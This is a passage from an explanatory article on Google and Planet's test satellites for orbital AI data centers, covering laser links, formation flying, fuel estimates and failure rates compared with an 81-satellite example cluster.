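A single satellite went up in October, several months ahead of that date. Beals called it "a very minimal test" in the NPR interview, and the pair is now due in 2027. Google has in effect split the original mission, testing the chips and their cooling first and the laser link later. Stanciuc, citing TechCrunch, writes that Google plans to launch the linked satellites if the chips hold up.

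The new order reduces the risk, because if the TPUs had failed at launch, Google would have lost one simple satellite instead of two expensive ones. But the first mission is supposed to last until about October 2027. If the pair launches before then, its builders will have only part of the results, and by the time they have the radiation data, changing the hardware may be difficult. They can use early findings about heat and still change the software after launch.

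The three test satellites will probably need only two rocket launches. Satellites meant to fly a few hundred meters apart should share a rocket, because it leaves them in almost the same orbital plane. If separate rockets left them in planes one degree apart, realigning them would take about 130 meters per second of delta-v, nearly as much as lowering a satellite from 650 to 350 kilometers. Information Age mentions only "a second satellite" for 2027, but Planet, NPR and TechCrunch describe two.

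### Planet's hopes for a larger program

Planet has launched more than 600 satellites, most of them shoebox-sized cameras called Doves and SuperDoves. On an earnings call in December 2025, its chief executive, Will Marshall, called the Google contract a "competitive win", according to SpaceNews' *Planet bets on orbital data centers in partnership with Google*. Marshall said that only SpaceX and Planet had built constellations on a large scale.

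That experience is more relevant to building satellites than to flying them in a tight cluster, because Planet's Doves fly many kilometers apart along their orbits. Marshall said the two satellites' tests would include formation flying and shedding the TPUs' heat.

Marshall gave two reasons for taking the contract. The first was that it fits with Owl, the imaging satellite that Planet is developing to replace the SuperDoves. The two test satellites will use Owl's bus, the body that holds the power, steering and communications equipment, but with larger solar panels. This saves Google from paying for a completely new design and helps Planet develop Owl. But a bus designed for a camera is very different from one designed for dozens of TPUs, so Google would need a different satellite for a real cluster, and some of what it learns about the Owl bus will not carry over.

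The second reason was "an option on a big program in the future". Marshall said the program could require thousands of satellites, but stressed that the work was still research and development. De Selding's *Dazzled by the vision of 1000s of satellites for orbital data centers* presents the call as an attempt to balance exciting investors with admitting that the technology is years away.

Marshall also told investors that Google and Planet both believed orbital data centers were "just a few years away" from making economic sense. Ten months later, Beals gave a more cautious forecast of more than five years. Beals's estimate seems safer, because Google would have to pay for the satellites that Planet would build.

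### What the pair could test

The two satellites will exchange data by laser. Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* adds that they will try out these links for machine-learning tasks divided between satellites. How much the mission shows about Suncatcher depends on the speed of the link and the distance between the satellites, but neither Planet's announcement nor the news reports give these figures.

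The laser link between the pair could run at anywhere from 800 gigabits per second, the speed of Google's bench test, to the planned 9.6 terabits. The top speed needs 24 transceivers, which would draw about 480 watts on each satellite, nearly half of what the first satellite generates. The pair will have more power than the first satellite, but Google may still prefer to use it for the chips. Google would learn almost as much using only a few colors of light, since combining many colors is routine in optical fibers. Aiming the beam from a moving, vibrating satellite and focusing it into a fiber in a vacuum is harder, and one color is enough to test that. Google would need at least two beams side by side to measure how much light strays from one into the other.

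Google has reason to fly the pair at several distances. The direction from one satellite to its neighbor swings by the same angle whether they are 200 meters or two kilometers apart, so Google can test the telescopes' tracking with the satellites at a safe distance. Several parallel beams work only at shorter distances, up to about 1.25 kilometers for a two-by-two array. At 100 to 200 meters, the pair would reproduce the conditions between direct neighbors in the example cluster.

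To check its fuel estimate, Google would need to fly the satellites in a wide formation instead. At 200 meters, countering the effect of the Earth's bulge should require changing speed by less than 2 millimeters per second a day, far too little to distinguish from ordinary corrections. At one kilometer, the figure is about 8 millimeters per second a day. CanX-5 used more than that in a single orbit, so Google would have to measure speed much better than the Canadian team did.

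Google must also decide whether to fly the two satellites in a passively safe pattern, as TanDEM-X and TerraSAR-X did. That would be prudent, but the flat example cluster lacks this protection, so the test would instead provide evidence for a tilted cluster, which needs more fuel.

The most direct test would be to run one AI job across both satellites and compare it with the same job on identical chips joined by fiber on the ground. Each satellite could hold half of the model's layers, or the two could train separate copies and average their gradients. If the job ran nearly as fast in orbit for weeks at a time, Google would have shown that a laser link can replace a cable between two parts of a computer. If the link often dropped out, Google could measure how much work each interruption wasted.

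### From two satellites to 81

The table compares the tests with the example cluster. For the cluster's power, it uses the Starlink satellite that stands in for Google's own.

| | First satellite | 2027 pair | Example cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 1 | 2 | 81 |
| Power of each | up to 1 kW | more than the first | about 28 kW |
| TPUs on each | 4, one running at a time | no published figure | dozens |
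| Running time without a pause | 15 to 20 minutes | no published figure | days to months |
| Laser links between satellites | none | 1 | 140 between direct neighbors |
| Pairs that could collide | none | 1 | 3,240 |
| Planned life | 1 year | no published figure | 5 years |

Faults that are too rare to matter much between two satellites would be frequent in a cluster. If each laser link dropped out once a month, two linked satellites would work without interruption nearly all the time, but a cluster with 140 links would have an interruption about every five hours. Google would have to count dropouts between test satellites for many months before it could predict the cluster's rate with any confidence.

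Three satellites are also too few to measure how often satellites fail. Even if all three worked for a full year, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% a year, at 95% confidence. A rate of 5% would be hard to notice in the tests, but it would leave the cluster with about four dead satellites a year, each drifting among its neighbors. Google could rehearse for such failures near the end of the mission by not controlling one of the two satellites for a few hours and checking whether the other can track it without receiving its position.

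Two satellites cannot reproduce some of the cluster's problems. Data never has to pass through a third satellite, so there is no intermediate point where it could back up. A satellite that dodges debris has only one neighbor to avoid. Most satellites in the grid would need four telescopes, each following a different neighbor while the same spinning wheels shake all of them. The smallest formation that could test this has five satellites, one in the center and four around it. In December 2025, Marshall said only the two demonstration satellites were planned so far.
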